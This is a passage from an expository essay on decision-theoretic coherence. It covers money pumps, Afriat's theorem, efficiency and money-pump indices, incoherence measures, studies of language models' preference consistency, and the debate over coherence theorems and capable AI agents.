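One could measure a utility function's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that calculates it. There are far fewer short programs than ways to behave. If an agent may face 20 situations with two options in each, it has $2^{20}$ possible policies, or just over a million. Only 1,023 programs are shorter than ten bits. If each calculated a function with a single best policy, fewer than one policy in a thousand would be best for any of these functions. So the claim that a simple utility function fits an agent isn't trivial.

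Unfortunately, a limit on the length of the utility function's program doesn't single out wasteful policies. Adding a few lines to a program for any policy turns it into a program for the function that gives 1 to histories that follow the policy and 0 to the rest, so a simple policy always has a simple utility function over histories. "Never move", "keep paying to go around the same three cities" and "leap once, then refuse to buy" are all very simple policies. The limit therefore allows wasteful behaviour that is easy to describe and rules out complicated behaviour, whether or not it is wasteful.

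A more useful test compares the length of the utility function with the length of the policy. The rules for what counts as winning at chess fit on a page, but a list of a strong player's moves in every possible position would fill a library. If wanting to win explains all those moves, you can use the utility function to predict moves in positions you haven't seen. For the agent that never moves, a utility function is no shorter than the policy and doesn't help you predict anything. This comparison measures how well a utility function explains behaviour, but it can't detect waste by itself, because someone could play just as skilfully to lose.

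Program length also depends on the programming language. In the discussion of *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one participant argued that this hardly matters, since translating between two languages adds at most a fixed number of bits. He thought that a rule-based policy, recast as a function over histories of the universe, would be astronomically long in any language that a physical system could use. Another replied that even a modest fixed number of bits can make the ranking of functions very different from one language to another, and that some ordinary physical systems might already count as maximizers of very odd functions. The first participant's claim about length can't hold for every rule, because a short rule such as "never move" has a short function in any ordinary language.

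One can instead restrict the form of the function, for example by requiring it to add up the value of each moment, which depends only on the state at that time. Suppose that a day in San Francisco is worth 6 to a traveller, a day in San Jose 5 and a day in Berkeley 4, and that each day's fare takes away 1. Circling through the three cities gives her an average of 4 a day, while staying in San Francisco gives her 6. Whatever the cities are worth, at least one is as good as the average of all three, so anyone who has a function of this form and dislikes paying fares would do better, on a long enough trip, to go there and stay than to keep circling.

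This restriction excludes the behaviour we wanted to exclude, but also some ordinary goals. Ngo imagines an author who wants at least one person to read her book in every year for the next thousand years. If we count the years with a reader, 999 is nearly as good as a thousand, but she wanted an unbroken run. She can't express her goal as a preference about the final state either, because by then the records may be lost or false.

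Similar questions arise in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from numerical rewards. Researchers usually assume that the current state contains everything about the past that matters for what happens next (the Markov assumption). In *Cohering Reinforcement Learning*, Harutyunyan, Dabney and Precup (2026) question whether maximizing reward should still be the central principle when this assumption fails. They argue that maximizing reward misses some of the structure of behaviour, and propose an alternative.

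### Caring about how one acts

Many people care about their own conduct as well as its results. Ngo mentions someone who wants to play a great song from beginning to end, and who wouldn't be satisfied with playing only the last note and falsely believing he had played the rest. A commenter on *Coherence of Caches and Agents* objects that Wentworth's contrast between long-term planners and rocks leaves out people like Bob, who wants to get out of debt but also to act with honour and integrity.

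If Bob could clear his debt by cheating a customer and doesn't, a utility function that counts only his final debt ranks his choice below cheating. By his own standards, he has given up money to stay honest, which isn't waste. But he can still be wasteful. Suppose he considers every lie equally bad. On Monday he lies to save $600, and on Tuesday he refuses to tell a lie that would save $700. If he had been honest on Monday and lied on Tuesday, he would have told just as many lies and had $100 more. The criterion applies to him as it did to Alice and her fruit, except that one of the goods he trades is honesty. If he won't lie for any amount of money, he is like the buyer of gold bars who put purity ahead of weight, and he need not waste anything.

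In exchanges during 2025 and 2026, writers on AI safety largely agreed that a utility function can include such concerns. Those who expect capable agents to act much like utility maximizers insisted that anyone who proposes an agent with both goals and rules should say how it trades one against the other. Otherwise it is easy to imagine a different trade-off in each case and assume that the agent will always do the right thing. They also warned against giving an agent different utility functions for different situations, because an agent using one may have a reason to avoid ever switching to another.

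One proposal from the other side avoids this problem with a single utility function. Imagine a trading program that seeks only profit. A second program gets 1 point for making the trade the first would make if that trade is legal, or for making no trade if it isn't. The second program passes up illegal profits, but it doesn't prefer to have them, so it wastes nothing by its own standards. Whether anyone can train a program to have these preferences, and whether it would keep them, are separate questions.

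Another example from these exchanges is a class of teenagers who play a share-trading game with pretend money. They love to make the prices match their favourite silly numbers, which leaves free gains everywhere for anyone who wants pretend money. The teenagers waste nothing by ignoring these gains, because they don't care how much pretend money they finish with. One reply was that they would soon run out of money, and players who traded more sensibly would then set the prices. A teenager who wants to see her favourite number again next week therefore has a reason to care about pretend money. If she can reach the same number today while losing less of it, and doesn't, she is wasting money she will need.

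## Measuring how much is wasted

So far, we have only asked whether an agent's choices fit a utility function and whether a trader can exploit the agent. Almost nobody passes such a yes-or-no test over hundreds of choices, so it is more useful to measure whether someone who fails loses 1% of her income or half of it. Economists have studied this mainly with shopping, because prices let them measure the loss in money.

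### Afriat's theorem

Suppose a shopper goes to the market twice. Write $(4,1)$ for a basket with 4 loaves of bread and 1 litre of milk.

| Visit | Price of bread | Price of milk | She buys | It costs | The other basket would have cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1 | $(4,1)$ | 9 | 6 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | $(1,4)$ | 9 | 6 |

On each visit she could have taken the other basket and kept 3, so each choice seems to show that she prefers the basket she took. The two choices therefore contradict each other.

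To generalize this, let $p_t$ be the prices on visit $t$ and $x_t$ the basket she buys, so that it costs $p_t \cdot x_t$. Her choice directly reveals that she likes $x_t$ at least as much as $x_s$ if she could have afforded $x_s$ that day, that is, if $p_t \cdot x_s \le p_t \cdot x_t$. A chain of such choices reveals the same thing indirectly. The *generalized axiom of revealed preference* says that if her choices reveal, directly or through a chain, that she likes $x_t$ at least as much as $x_s$, then

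$$p_s \cdot x_t \ge p_s \cdot x_s.$$

In words, $x_t$ must not have been cheaper than $x_s$ on the day she bought $x_s$. The shopper violates the axiom because $(4,1)$ would have cost 6 on the day she paid 9 for $(1,4)$.

Sydney Afriat proved in 1967 that a finite list of purchases satisfies this axiom exactly when there is a continuous, increasing and concave utility function under which every basket was the best the shopper could afford that day. *Revealed Rationality* (Andrews, 2026) uses the theorem as one of three ways to test AI systems without knowing the right answers.

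If her choices maximize an increasing utility function, they satisfy the axiom. Each link in a chain from $x_t$ to $x_s$ leads to a basket with the same utility or less, so $x_t$ has at least as much utility as $x_s$. If $x_t$ had been cheaper than $x_s$ on visit $s$, she could have bought $x_t$ plus a little more of everything and been better off, so she would not have chosen $x_s$.

For the other direction, Afriat looked for a number $u_t$ and a positive number $\lambda_t$ for each visit such that, for every pair of visits,

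$$u_s \le u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x_s - x_t).$$

The hard part of the proof is showing that the axiom guarantees such numbers exist. Given the numbers, let $U(x)$ be the smallest value of $u_t + \lambda_t\, p_t \cdot (x - x_t)$ over all visits. The inequalities make $U(x_s)$ equal to $u_s$, and any basket she could have afforded on visit $s$ gets at most $u_s$, so $x_s$ was the best available. For the shopper, the inequalities would require $u_2 \le u_1 - 3\lambda_1$ and $u_1 \le u_2 - 3\lambda_2$. Then $u_1$ and $u_2$ would each have to be smaller than the other, so no increasing utility function fits her choices.

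The theorem needs the function to be increasing for the same reason that Alice had to prefer more fruit to less. Without that condition, a function that ranks $(4,1)$ and $(1,4)$ above everything else would fit.

If the shopper has one stable ranking of baskets, she wasted at least 3 on one of the visits. If she likes $(4,1)$ at least as much as $(1,4)$, she overspent on the second visit. Otherwise, she overspent on the first. As with Alice's fruit, an onlooker can tell that she made a mistake but not on which visit.

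Even if she has no stable ranking, she wasted money if the food keeps and she cares only about how much she has in the end. By buying $(1,4)$ first and $(4,1)$ second, she would have had the same 5 loaves and 5 litres for 12 instead of 18. A similar reordering saves money for any violation. If she buys each basket at the visit before it in the circle, no basket costs more than the one it replaces, and at least one costs less. She would need to know the prices in advance. The swap would not help if she wanted bread on the first day and milk on the second, and neither keeps.

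Someone who satisfies the axiom can still buy at the wrong time. Suppose the shopper is richer on her second visit and buys $(10,12)$ for 34. That basket would have cost 32 on the first visit, when she spent only 9, so her choices don't conflict. Yet she pays 43 in total, and would have paid 38 if she had bought the two baskets in the opposite order. Whether she wasted money depends on whether she could have borrowed enough to buy the larger basket on the first visit, and whether she needed it on the day of the second. *Money Pumps and Bounded Rationality* (2024) distinguishes two notions of a money pump, which correspond to two notions of utility maximization.

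### Two ways to measure a violation

Afriat also proposed an *efficiency index*. Suppose we count a purchase as revealing a preference only over baskets that cost at most a fraction $e$ of what the shopper spent. The index is the upper limit of the values of $e$ at which the contradictions disappear. She spent 9 each time and the other basket cost 6, so her choices stop conflicting when $9e$ falls to 6, which gives an index of $2/3$.

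This means that we must let her waste up to a third of her budget on each visit before an increasing utility function fits her choices. Dembo, Kariv and colleagues (2026) read the index this way in *Ever since Ellsberg*, where they say that a person wastes up to that fraction of each budget. *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index* (2024) defends a similar interpretation, in which she spends more than she needs to for the satisfaction she gets, and mentions a psychological one, in which she can't tell similar baskets apart.

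Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, instead asked how much a trader could take from her. He could buy $(1,4)$ at the first day's prices and $(4,1)$ at the second day's, for 6 each, and sell her each basket for the 9 she is willing to pay on the other day. For a circle of purchases $x_1, \dots, x_n$, with $x_{n+1} = x_1$, the *money pump index* is his profit as a share of her spending:

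$$\frac{\sum_k p_k \cdot (x_k - x_{k+1})}{\sum_k p_k \cdot x_k}.$$

For the shopper, the index is $(3+3)/18 = 1/3$. The trader is fictional, and the authors take no position on whether real traders drive such shoppers out of the market. But his profit of 6 is also what she would have saved by swapping the order of her two purchases, so the index measures actual waste if the food keeps and she knew the prices.

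The two measures agree in this case. She wasted up to a third of each budget by one measure and a third of the total by the other. The measures give different results if we change the second basket.

| First visit, prices (2, 1) | Second visit, prices (1, 2) | Efficiency index | Money pump index |
|---|---|---|---|
| $(4,1)$ for 9 | $(1,4)$ for 9 | 2/3 | 3/9 |
| $(4,1)$ for 9 | $(0,6)$ for 12 | 2/3 | 3/7 |
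| $(4,1)$ for 9 | $(0,9)$ for 18 | 1 | 4/9 |

The efficiency index depends only on the smallest budget cut that would break the cycle, while the money pump index adds up the possible savings at every step. In the last row, $(0,9)$ would have cost her whole budget of 9 on the first visit, so with even slightly less money she could not have afforded it, and the contradiction would disappear. The efficiency index is therefore 1, as if she had made no mistake, although she could have saved 12 of the 27 she spent.

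A utility function that fits the last shopper to within about a tenth of one per cent has to be very strange. It must rank 9 litres of milk at least as high as 15 loaves and a litre, but 8.99 litres no higher than 4 loaves and a litre. Hardly anyone cares that much about the last hundredth of a litre. Echenique and colleagues give a three-purchase example where the efficiency index is again 1 and the money pump index can be as close to 1 as you like.

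Exact ties like the one in the last row are rare in practice. Andrews assumes that prices are drawn at random from continuous distributions, and that choices use up the budget and depend only on that day's prices and income. He proves that the efficiency index then equals 1 only when the axiom holds. He also notes, as a drawback of money pump indices, that they can jump when a purchase changes only slightly.

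Each measure describes one circle, or the worst one, but a long list of purchases may contain many: 26 purchases allow about $4 \times 10^{25}$ possible circles. Echenique, Lee and Shum therefore searched only circles of up to four purchases and took the average or median for each household. In a comment on the article, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing these averages and medians over all circles is too hard to be practical for large data sets.

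### Why an easy test proves little

A shopper who chose at random would probably pass the test above. Suppose she spends exactly 9 on each visit and every way of dividing it is equally likely. Her first basket would have cost less than 9 on the second visit only if it holds more than 3 loaves, and her second would have cost less than 9 on the first visit only if it holds more than 3 litres. Each of these has a one-in-three chance of happening. She violates the axiom only if both happen, so she passes eight times in nine. After twenty separate pairs of visits like these, fewer than one in ten random shoppers would have passed every time.

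Two choices that each use up their budget cannot violate the axiom if one budget lies entirely inside the other, as when income doubles and prices stay the same. This problem is common in surveys because incomes tend to vary much more than prices. Almost anybody can therefore look consistent, even over many purchases, if few of the budgets cross.

A popular check is to generate random purchases from the same budgets and count how many violate the axiom. It gave an odd result for the supermarket data that Echenique, Lee and Shum used. Only 3 or 4 of the 494 simulated households violated the axiom, compared with 396 of the real ones. Echenique and his colleagues attribute this to the check rather than the data, because random behaviour can come close to satisfying the axiom. They argue that one should instead compare shoppers with a specific model of irrational behaviour, but they didn't find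 a satisfactory one, since there are many ways to be irrational.

### What shoppers lose

The 494 households bought food at four grocery stores in an American city between June 1991 and June 1993. The authors grouped each household's purchases into 26 four-week baskets and looked only for inconsistencies within a household.

| | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Money pump index, pairs of periods | 5.97% | 6.22% |
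| One minus the efficiency index, pairs of periods | 2.40% | 2.63% |
| Number of violating pairs, out of 325 | 2 | 3.0 |

About 80 per cent of households violated the axiom at least once, but the violations were small. At the average monthly food bill of $213, a money pump index of 6 per cent comes to about $12.80 for each month involved in a violation. Three violating pairs of months at that rate come to about $77, out of roughly $5,500 spent on food over the two years.

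Even that may overstate the waste. The study had only shelf prices, and about 14 per cent of purchases took place at other prices, mainly because of coupons. It tested whether errors of that size could explain the violations, assuming that an extra dollar mattered equally to a household in every period, and couldn't rule out that explanation for any household. It could rule it out in about 5 per cent of cases only when the assumed errors were cut to a fifth of their original size. The test tends to miss real violations, so these results don't prove that the households were consistent.

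Seasonal changes in taste do not seem to explain the money pump indices. If they did, the indices for ice cream should have been larger between summer and winter than between two seasons of low demand, but the average was 1.52 per cent for summer and winter and 2.16 per cent for winter and spring. Disagreements within families also seem an unlikely explanation, because smaller households had higher indices than larger ones. Older, poorer and less educated households had higher indices too. Echenique, Lee and Shum note that Choi and colleagues found some of the same patterns with the efficiency index in a large field experiment.

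Experiments can offer budgets that cross much more often. Aguiar and Kashaev (2026), in *GARP-EFM*, use data from 154 people who each made choices from 50 budgets. Only 20 of them, or 13 per cent, satisfied the axiom throughout. But a person who slips once in 50 choices fails along with someone who chooses at random, so measuring how much anybody lost requires an index.

### Degrees of incoherent belief

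We can also measure how far somebody's probabilities are from being consistent. The person who gives heads a 60 per cent chance and tails a 70 per cent chance is certain to lose 30 cents to a trader who sells him a one-dollar ticket on each. Two-dollar tickets would double the loss, so we have to divide the loss by the size of the bets to measure the inconsistency. Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane developed measures of incoherence along these lines.

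In the version that Andrews uses, $b_i$ is the trader's stake on event $E_i$, which is negative if he bets against it, and $p_i$ is the probability the other person gives it. The degree of incoherence is

$$L = \max_{b}\ \min_{\omega}\ \sum_i b_i\,\bigl(1_{E_i}(\omega) - p_i\bigr), \qquad \text{where } \sum_i |b_i| \le 1.$$

Here $1_{E_i}(\omega)$ is 1 if $E_i$ happens in state of the world $\omega$ and 0 if it doesn't. $L$ is the largest profit the trader can guarantee per dollar of stakes, and de Finetti's theorem implies that it is zero exactly when some set of consistent probabilities fits. For the coin, the trader does best by betting 50 cents against each side, which earns him 15 cents however it lands. Someone who gives heads and tails 51 per cent each scores 1 cent.

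The score depends on what we divide by. If we divide the 30 cents by the $1.30 that the person pays for his two tickets, he loses 23 per cent instead of 15. The score also doesn't measure accuracy. Someone who is certain that a fair coin will land heads has a score of zero, but he will still lose his bets on heads half the time.

A person's purchases can also imply conflicting beliefs. Suppose a farmer can buy wet claims, which each deliver a sack of grain if the season is wet, and dry claims, which each deliver one if it is dry. When wet claims cost 2 and dry claims cost 1, she buys 4 wet and 1 dry. Later, when wet claims cost 1 and dry claims cost 2, she buys 10 wet and 40 dry. Her purchases satisfy Afriat's axiom, because she couldn't have afforded the second purchase on the first day. But if she maximizes expected utility, and each extra sack matters no more to her than the last, the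 first purchase implies that she thinks a wet season is at least twice as likely as a dry one, and the second implies that she thinks a dry season is at least twice as likely as a wet one.

In 2015, Echenique and Saito found a necessary and sufficient condition for purchases of this kind to fit a single set of probabilities and a single concave utility function for money. Andrews turns it into a score between 0 and 1, like Afriat's index. The farmer fails the condition, but she needn't have wasted anything, since a utility function over combinations of wet and dry claims fits her purchases. For example, her needs may differ between wet and dry seasons, which the condition rules out.

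### Language models with imaginary budgets

Language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, can answer thousands of such questions cheaply. In 2023, Chen and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, budgets to divide in four settings: risky investments, payments at different times, gifts to others, and food. Andrews reports that its average efficiency index was above 0.997 in every setting, higher than people's in comparable experiments. He points out that there were few budgets and that each covered only two goods.

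*When Experimental Economics Meets Large Language Models* (2025) repeated the exercise with a GPT model, DeepSeek, Qwen and Llama. It ran each model 100 times per setting, with 25 decisions per run, and found that GPT and DeepSeek did better than people. It also simulated 100 agents who chose at random, to check that the budgets could reveal inconsistent choices.

Other results are less stable. According to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that telling a model to answer as a biotechnology expert or an economist made it violate Afriat's axiom substantially more often. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) warns that such results depend on the prompt, the model, its version and the subject. It adds that the theory describes a single agent choosing from budgets, whereas these tests treat a written prompt as the budget and the model's text as the basket.

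It is also hard to say what a model would lose by failing. When the shopper overspends by 3, she has 3 less for other things, but the model's money is imaginary. A low score therefore means waste only if the model would make the same choices with resources that it, or the person it works for, cares about.

### A ranking of 500 outcomes

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have consistent preferences about the world in general. They wrote 500 descriptions of possible events, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They asked 23 language models which of two events they would prefer, and required each to answer with a single letter. They asked each question repeatedly, with the events in both orders, to estimate the probability that a model would choose one event over the other.

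To fit a utility function to these probabilities, they gave each event $o$ a bell curve of possible utilities with mean $\mu(o)$ and variance $\sigma^2(o)$. If a model draws a utility for each event and picks the higher one, it chooses $x$ over $y$ with probability

$$\Phi(d/s).$$

Here $d$ is the mean for $x$ minus the mean for $y$, $s$ is the square root of the sum of the two variances, and $\Phi(z)$ is the area under the standard bell curve to the left of $z$. The fit improved as models got larger. In the largest models, fewer than 1 per cent of triples of events formed a circle. Tossing coins to answer would produce a circle a quarter of the time, because two of the eight possible sets of answers are circular.

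The larger models also came closer to following expected utility theory. Their answers about lotteries over events implied utilities close to the average utility of the prizes. When asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time.

The authors interpret more decisive answers as a sign that preferences are becoming complete. But if a model must answer with one letter, its answers can't show a gap in its preferences. The prizewinner who is torn between Austin and Boston would look perfectly decisive if she had to pick one and always picked the city that came first in the alphabet.

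One of their own results suggests inconsistency. They offered models $1,000 now or some multiple of it after 1 to 60 months. GPT-4o's answers fitted a hyperbolic discount curve closely and a constant discount rate poorly. In other models, the hyperbolic fit improved with size. Someone who keeps applying such a curve as time passes may pay to switch to a later payment and then pay again to switch back. The experiment tested what Halevy calls stationarity. GPT-4o never had to choose again when a payment came closer, so we don't know whether it would have reversed its choices.

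### Sweetening the options

Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026), in *Incoherent Values?*, made some of the same events gradually better or worse. If you prefer $A$ to $B$, you should normally also prefer an improved version of $A$ to $B$, so a model should choose an event at least as often when it is improved. They built 100 ladders, each with seven versions of an event, and had each model choose between every version and each of 30 other events, 20 times per pair. For each model, they then calculated the share of the 3,000 pairings of a ladder with another event in which the model's rate of choosing the ladder's version never fell as the version improved.

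| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 80.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | 79.5% | 70.7% |

The average over 16 model versions was 59.5 per cent. When the models compared two versions of the same event directly, they agreed with the order of the ladders and picked the better version 97.3 per cent of the time on average. So they often preferred $A$ to $B$ and an improved $A$ to $A$, but preferred $B$ to the improved $A$, or at least chose the improved $A$ over $B$ less reliably than they chose the original.

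Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar conclude that reasoning before answering makes models more consistent, but greater size doesn't. In the GPT-5.4 family, the mid-sized model did best both with and without reasoning. GLM-4.5, however, did worse with reasoning than without. Results also varied by subject. With reasoning, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 100 per cent on questions about life and species and 47 per cent on religion.

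This measure is strict, because one small dip among seven rates counts as a failure even if the other six are in order. If a model chose a version half the time at random, its rate over 20 independent trials would typically be off by about 11 percentage points, easily enough to cause a dip. The authors set the randomness in the answers as low as possible, and they report that models mostly chose the same option nearly every time, so chance can't explain all the failures. The best rising curve fitted to each set of seven rates accounted for 93 per cent of the variation on average. A single ranking can therefore predict most of a model's answers and still be wrong about many of the small differences that a trader would use.

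### One noisy ranking or several

Inconsistent answers may come from a single ranking applied with random errors. *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026) notes that researchers have found human choices and moral judgements to be transitive once they allow for such errors.

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, looked for patterns that random errors can't produce. They gave seven models every pair from four sets of 50 items and asked which joke was funnier, which person a runaway car should sacrifice, which American city had more people, or which isotope had a longer half-life. Suppose a model has one ranking, and its scores for all items are subject to the same kind of independent error. If it chooses $A$ over $B$ 60 per cent of the time and $B$ over $C$ 80 per cent of the time, it should choose $A$ over $C$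 at least 80 per cent of the time. The models broke this rule much more often than chance would explain, even with the wording and the order of the options fixed.

This doesn't directly refute the statistical model that Mazeika and his co-authors used, because they let the amount of error differ between events. Suppose a language model's utility for $A$ varies a lot and its utilities for $B$ and $C$ hardly vary. It could then choose $A$ over $B$ 58 per cent of the time and $B$ over $C$ 98 per cent of the time, but $A$ over $C$ only 73 per cent of the time. Circular preferences are harder to reconcile with the statistical model. OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B tended to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete. No single ranking with independent errors of either kind could produce that circle in the underlying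 probabilities.

Chawla and colleagues propose that each answer comes from one of several rankings, chosen at random, as if a different member of a committee answered each time. This approach often predicted new answers better than a single ranking did. The number of rankings needed depended on the subject as well as the model. Gemma 4 31B, a Google model, needed only one for the runaway car but about three for jokes.

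Whether such a model would lose money depends on how long it keeps a ranking. Suppose it is equally likely to use any of three rankings, from best to worst: $A$, $B$, $C$; or $B$, $C$, $A$; or $C$, $A$, $B$. A trader offers to swap its $A$ for $C$, then its $C$ for $B$, then its $B$ for $A$, each for a small fee. If the model draws a new ranking for every offer, it has a two-in-three chance of accepting each one and accepts all three about 30 per cent of the time. If it keeps the same ranking for the whole conversation, it never accepts all three. Asking about each swap in a separate conversation would show circular preferences in both cases, so that test can't distinguish between them.

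### Wording, order and action

Some models' choices depend heavily on where an option appears. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) gave models identical portfolios to choose between and measured whether they treated the two labels equally. On a scale where 1 is ideal, Gemma 4 scored 0.000 and Qwen 3 14B scored 0.001. Most models had nearly perfect scores for completeness, and all preferred more to less. The models did worst on the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the requirement that adding a third option shouldn't change the choice between the first two. The two models with the strong label bias had the lowest scores on it.

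Researchers disagree about how to count changes in choice caused by the order or wording of a problem. Mazeika, Yin and their co-authors average over both orders, so a model that always picks the first option appears indifferent. Andrews would count a model as inconsistent if rewording the same problem changes its answer. Averaging makes sense for learning what a model values overall, but a trader can choose how to word an offer. If a diner always takes whichever pizza the waiter names first, he can sell her a swap as often as he likes by naming the other pizza first, even though she has no preference on average over both orders.

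A program may ask a language model to score options based on a customer's description of what she wants, then pick the option with the highest score. Any waste caused by the model's judgements would then fall on the customer. *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent* (2026) tested whether the averages of such scores fit one stable utility function measured in dollars and found that they don't.

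A model may also give consistent answers that have little to do with what it does. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to the choices of seven models in four subjects, and these utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of the choices held out from the fitting. The paper still reports a gap between the models' utilities and their behaviour. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred preferences from models' choices between actions with uncertain results. These preferences described later actions substantially better than the preferences the models stated.

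A few studies come closer to measuring exposure directly. Andrews describes a 2025 study in which Chadwick and colleagues constructed Dutch books and money pumps against the inconsistent answers of language models. Also in 2025, Paleka and colleagues measured the improvement an adversary could guarantee over a model's forecasts of logically related events. They found substantial inconsistencies even in models that reason at length, and more consistent models forecast more accurately. Chandak and colleagues found that training a model to predict events correctly made its forecasts more consistent, although the training didn't aim at consistency.

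### Scoring a policy

Other researchers have tried to score behaviour without asking about preferences. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, compared two ways to produce a policy for a reinforcement-learning agent. The first is to pick its moves at random, and the second is to pick a reward function at random and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it. They call a policy more goal-directed the more likely it is to have come from the second method rather than the first. If both methods are equally common and a classifier gives an 80 per cent chance that a policy came from the second, the policy's score is $0.8/0.2 = 4$.

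They tested this in 10,000 small random environments with ten states and four moves, where the agent could always stay where it was. They found optimal policies for half the environments and used random policies in the rest. The most useful clue for telling the two apart was how often a policy stayed put, since optimal policies did so less. You couldn't use that clue to detect waste, because the traveller who pays to circle three cities never stays put.

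They also fine-tuned LLaMA-2-7B, a language model from Meta, on maths problems. Some copies learned from one random word fragment in each text and others from every fragment, to imitate the difference between rare and frequent rewards. A classifier could distinguish the two groups by their internal activity, even when it had been trained on a different set of maths problems. The analogy is loose, because getting feedback on few word fragments doesn't give a model a distant goal.

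Wentworth would score a policy only against a much later goal, because rewards at every step can make any policy optimal. A reply to him proposed a test for a region where the agent gets no rewards until it leaves. The test first checks whether the agent takes the shortest path to whichever exit it uses. It then checks whether the agent's choices are consistent about how many extra steps one exit is worth over another. If the agent walks 5 steps to the north exit when the south exit is only 2 steps away, the north exit must be worth at least 3 extra steps to it. Walking 4 steps to the south exit from somewhere else, when the north exit is 1 step away, would contradict that. Finally, the test checks whether the comparisons between pairs of exits form a single ranking. The number of unnecessary steps would measure waste directly, provided that the agent would rather arrive sooner.

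## What the criteria imply about capable agents

Researchers can only score agents that already exist. Writers on AI safety have mostly used the criterion of waste for something more ambitious, which is to predict how machines much more capable than today's will behave. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

1. An agent that doesn't behave as if it maximized expected utility is liable to follow dominated strategies.
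2. Sufficiently capable agents don't follow dominated strategies.
3. So sufficiently capable agents behave as if they maximized expected utility.

The conclusion is only about behaviour. A machine could satisfy it without storing any probabilities or utilities, just as Yudkowsky's fruit trader needn't have a price for plums in mind.

"Liable" here means exposed to waste, whether or not any waste occurs. If the second premise means only that capable agents rarely lose anything, an agent with circular preferences could satisfy it, and the conclusion wouldn't follow. The premise has to mean that capable agents aren't even exposed to waste, which is much harder to establish.

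### What the theorems prove

In 2007, Omohundro claimed to derive von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem from the absence of vulnerabilities instead of from axioms. Yudkowsky took up the argument. His *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* asks why an AI would care which decision theory is popular with academics. He answers that many theorems, each about a different kind of mistake, lead to the same structure of probabilities and utilities, and that no rival theory has comparable support. He has also made the weaker prediction that a highly capable agent will look consistent to us, because if it is much better than we are at finding waste, we won't be able to point to any that remains.

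In *There are no coherence theorems*, Thornley denies that any theorem states the first premise. He goes through the results that people usually cite.

| Result | Starting point | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern | Preferences between lotteries satisfy four axioms | The agent maximizes expected utility, given the probabilities |
| Savage; Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences satisfy other sets of axioms | The agent maximizes expected utility, with probabilities derived from its preferences |
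| Cox | Degrees of belief satisfy certain conditions | They behave like probabilities |
| Dutch books | Degrees of belief, or ways of changing them, break the rules of probability | Some set of bets guarantees a loss |
| Complete class | The agent already has complete and transitive preferences over results | Any undominated policy is best for some set of probabilities, or a limit of such policies |

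Dominated strategies don't appear in the first three rows. Dutch books involve a sure loss, but they restrict an agent's beliefs rather than its preferences. The complete class theorem comes closest, but it doesn't apply to someone like the prizewinner, who has a preferential gap between Austin and Boston. Thornley finds that Omohundro's derivation also ignores such gaps, treating preferences without circles as if they must rank everything. He adds that it overlooks the continuity axiom.

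Gustafsson's money pumps connect the axioms to losses, or nearly do for continuity. But Gustafsson published them in 2022, after most of the essays that relied on such a connection, and wanted to show what rationality requires. Predicting how machines will behave takes a different argument. Gustafsson may call an agent with gaps in its preferences irrational, but the agent can avoid losing money by remembering what it has turned down.

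### Which part of the dispute is about words

One critic replied that Thornley had defined "coherence theorem" too narrowly. On Yudkowsky's looser definition, it is a theorem that if an agent avoids some kind of self-defeating behavior, we can view it as consistent in some corresponding way. The critic thought that von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem obviously qualifies, and that the name of a rough category shouldn't depend on whether arguments built on it succeed. Thornley didn't mind how others used the name. He objected that whichever kinds of self-defeating behavior and consistency one chooses, either no such theorem exists or the theorem doesn't support the conclusion about AI.

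Another critic objected to Thornley's contrast between theorems, which one can prove outright, and money-pump arguments, which need substantive assumptions. The critic argued that theorems have assumptions too, since they are typically conditional statements, and that one could turn any money-pump argument into a theorem by listing its assumptions. This is true, but listing the assumptions doesn't make them any more likely to hold for a real machine.

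The same critic offered a small theorem that assumes there are no money pumps. Let $A(x,y)$ be the most an agent would pay to move from $x$ to $y$, where a negative number means it would need compensation. If no round trip has a positive total, then an agent that would pay to move from $x$ to $y$ and from $y$ to $z$ must need compensation to move from $z$ back to $x$. Thornley accepted this but pointed out that it only rules out cycles.

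With finitely many options, one can get a little more from the same assumption. Let $u(x)$ be the largest total the agent would pay along any chain of moves that ends at $x$, counting 0 for making no moves. There is a largest total because going round a circle never adds to it. One way to end at $y$ is to get to $x$ first and then move, so

$$u(y) \ge u(x) + A(x,y), \qquad\text{or}\qquad A(x,y) \le u(y) - u(x).$$

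The agent therefore never pays more for a move than the move is worth under $u$. Conversely, if some function satisfies this inequality, the payments around any circle can't add up to more than zero. So an agent of this kind is open to a money pump exactly when no such function exists.

This does link waste to utility functions, but the link is limited. The agent's prices must stay the same regardless of its past actions and how much money it has, and the function doesn't cover gambles. The agent's preferences can also have gaps. If the prizewinner wants $5 to swap Austin for Boston and $5 to swap back, any function that values the two trips within $5 of each other fits those prices.

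Thornley and this critic ended up agreeing about most of the mathematics. They still disagreed about how to present it, specifically whether a plain-English summary has to mention completeness. None of the theorems establishes whether capable agents will have complete preferences, which is an empirical question.

### The price of never being exposed

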